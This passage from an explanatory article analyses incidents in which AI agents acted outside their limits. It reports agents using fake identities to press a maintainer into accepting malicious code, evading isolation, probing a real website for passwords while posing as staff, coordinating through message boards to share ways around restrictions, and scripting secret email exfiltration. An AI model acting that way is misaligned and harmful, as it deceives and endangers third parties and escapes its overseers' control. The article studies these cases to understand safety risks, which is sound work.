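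The runs also weren't independent, though these percentages treat them as if they were. AISI had given the agents no message board, but one agent left messages on the public internet offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. If the first agent had left nothing behind, agents might have acted outside their limits in fewer of the later runs.

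In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to.

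The agents' goal was apparently to solve the challenge, and the conditions made it easier for them to act outside their limits. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because in other runs an agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

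If a test counts only completed attacks, a difference between two models can come from skill as well as from readiness to try. Suppose that, in a simulation, an older model completes a forbidden attack in 6% of its runs and a newer one in 30%. Both may have tried in 30% of runs, with the newer model always succeeding and the older one succeeding one time in five. In that case, the newer model wouldn't have tried more often, but it would still have completed more attacks, which is what matters to a target.

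### An impossible task and an order never to give up

In October, the safety company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organization Epoch AI. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents had repeated instructions never to give up or stop, and that the model's built-in safeguards were on. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't verified this.

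On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and restricted records. Epoch AI noticed and gave the agents a way to message its staff. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages, posing as Epoch AI employees in some of them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events that month and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

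Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the website, but several agents got back to the real one. They also set up a shared message board to exchange ways around the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. The company eventually isolated the agents from the internet, and it suspended all its tests on 2 November. It admitted that it should have asked Epoch AI for permission.

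It is hard to work out from this case how often agents break rules, because Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number of agents (80 in total, 40 in the first event) but not how many of them broke one. The case is better evidence about the conditions in which agents break rules. Agents from a different developer, on a task unrelated to hacking, also responded to an impossible goal by looking for forbidden routes and for each other.

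### From test runs to ordinary use

It would be a mistake to conclude from AISI's July test that agents attack strangers in 8% of ordinary runs. The share in ordinary use is an average over every kind of situation that agents meet, weighted by how often each one arises:

share in use = sum of (frequency of situation × share of runs that go wrong in it).

Testers often choose difficult situations. Suppose a model goes wrong in 20% of runs when its task is impossible, its internet access is open and its filters are off, and in 0.01% of runs otherwise. If every test run has those three conditions, the measured rate is 20%. If only one run in 10,000 has them in ordinary use, the model goes wrong in about 12 of every 100,000 runs, and about ten of those 12 happen in situations the test never covered.

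Safeguards affect what happens when an agent exceeds its limits, as well as how often agents do so. OpenAI (2026) claims that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. If so, ordinary customers' agents might make the same attempt but get much less far. However, this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and it concerns detection rather than how often agents would try.

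The number of agents in one place matters too. Agents working for separate customers on separate systems would have a harder time finding each other than thousands of agents sharing OpenAI's research infrastructure. A company running thousands of long-lived agents on one network would be closer to the July conditions, and might well give some of them impossible tasks without realizing it.

### Partial optimizers or overzealous workers

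On one reading, these agents optimized only some of the time but still had real effects. They stayed within their limits in most runs, but in the rest they planned around obstacles and drew others into the effort. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a significant loss of control and said similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

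On the other reading, the agents were doing their assigned tasks and went too far because the conditions were unusual. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

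Some people put more of the blame on the tests. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, a security company that oversaw tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google hacked outside systems. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says that his company had set up the isolation incorrectly and that the models hadn't subverted any safeguards. He has an interest in calling the problem simple, and the incorrect setup explains only how the models reached outside systems, not why they attacked them. His explanation also doesn't fit the July attack, in which agents got around the controls meant to isolate them.

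The two readings are compatible, since one describes how the agents pursued a goal and the other describes where the goal came from. A system that gets its goal from a prompt and then plans to reach it by forbidden means is still optimizing on that input. The readings differ on what would happen after the task ended. If the goal lasts only as long as the task, then solvable tasks, firm limits and proper isolation should prevent most of the harm. Those measures would help less if agents acquire aims that outlast their tasks.

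Much of the evidence from July suggests that the agents were pursuing a goal that came from their task. They lost interest in Hugging Face as they failed to find anything there about the scorer, which they wouldn't have done if they had mainly wanted to cause damage or gain power. But they understood their limits. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part, though such doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

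The agents that gave up their own chances of passing are harder to explain as pursuing an assigned task. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, to get information for the others. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run, and it eventually agreed. Most of these volunteers seem to have believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated another agent's request as a new instruction. If so, a message could change an agent's goal as well as help it pursue one.

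A smaller incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits neither reading well. After its context (the text available to the model) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, the agent wasn't taking an assigned task too far, and it may have applied a learned response in the wrong situation rather than pursued a lasting goal.
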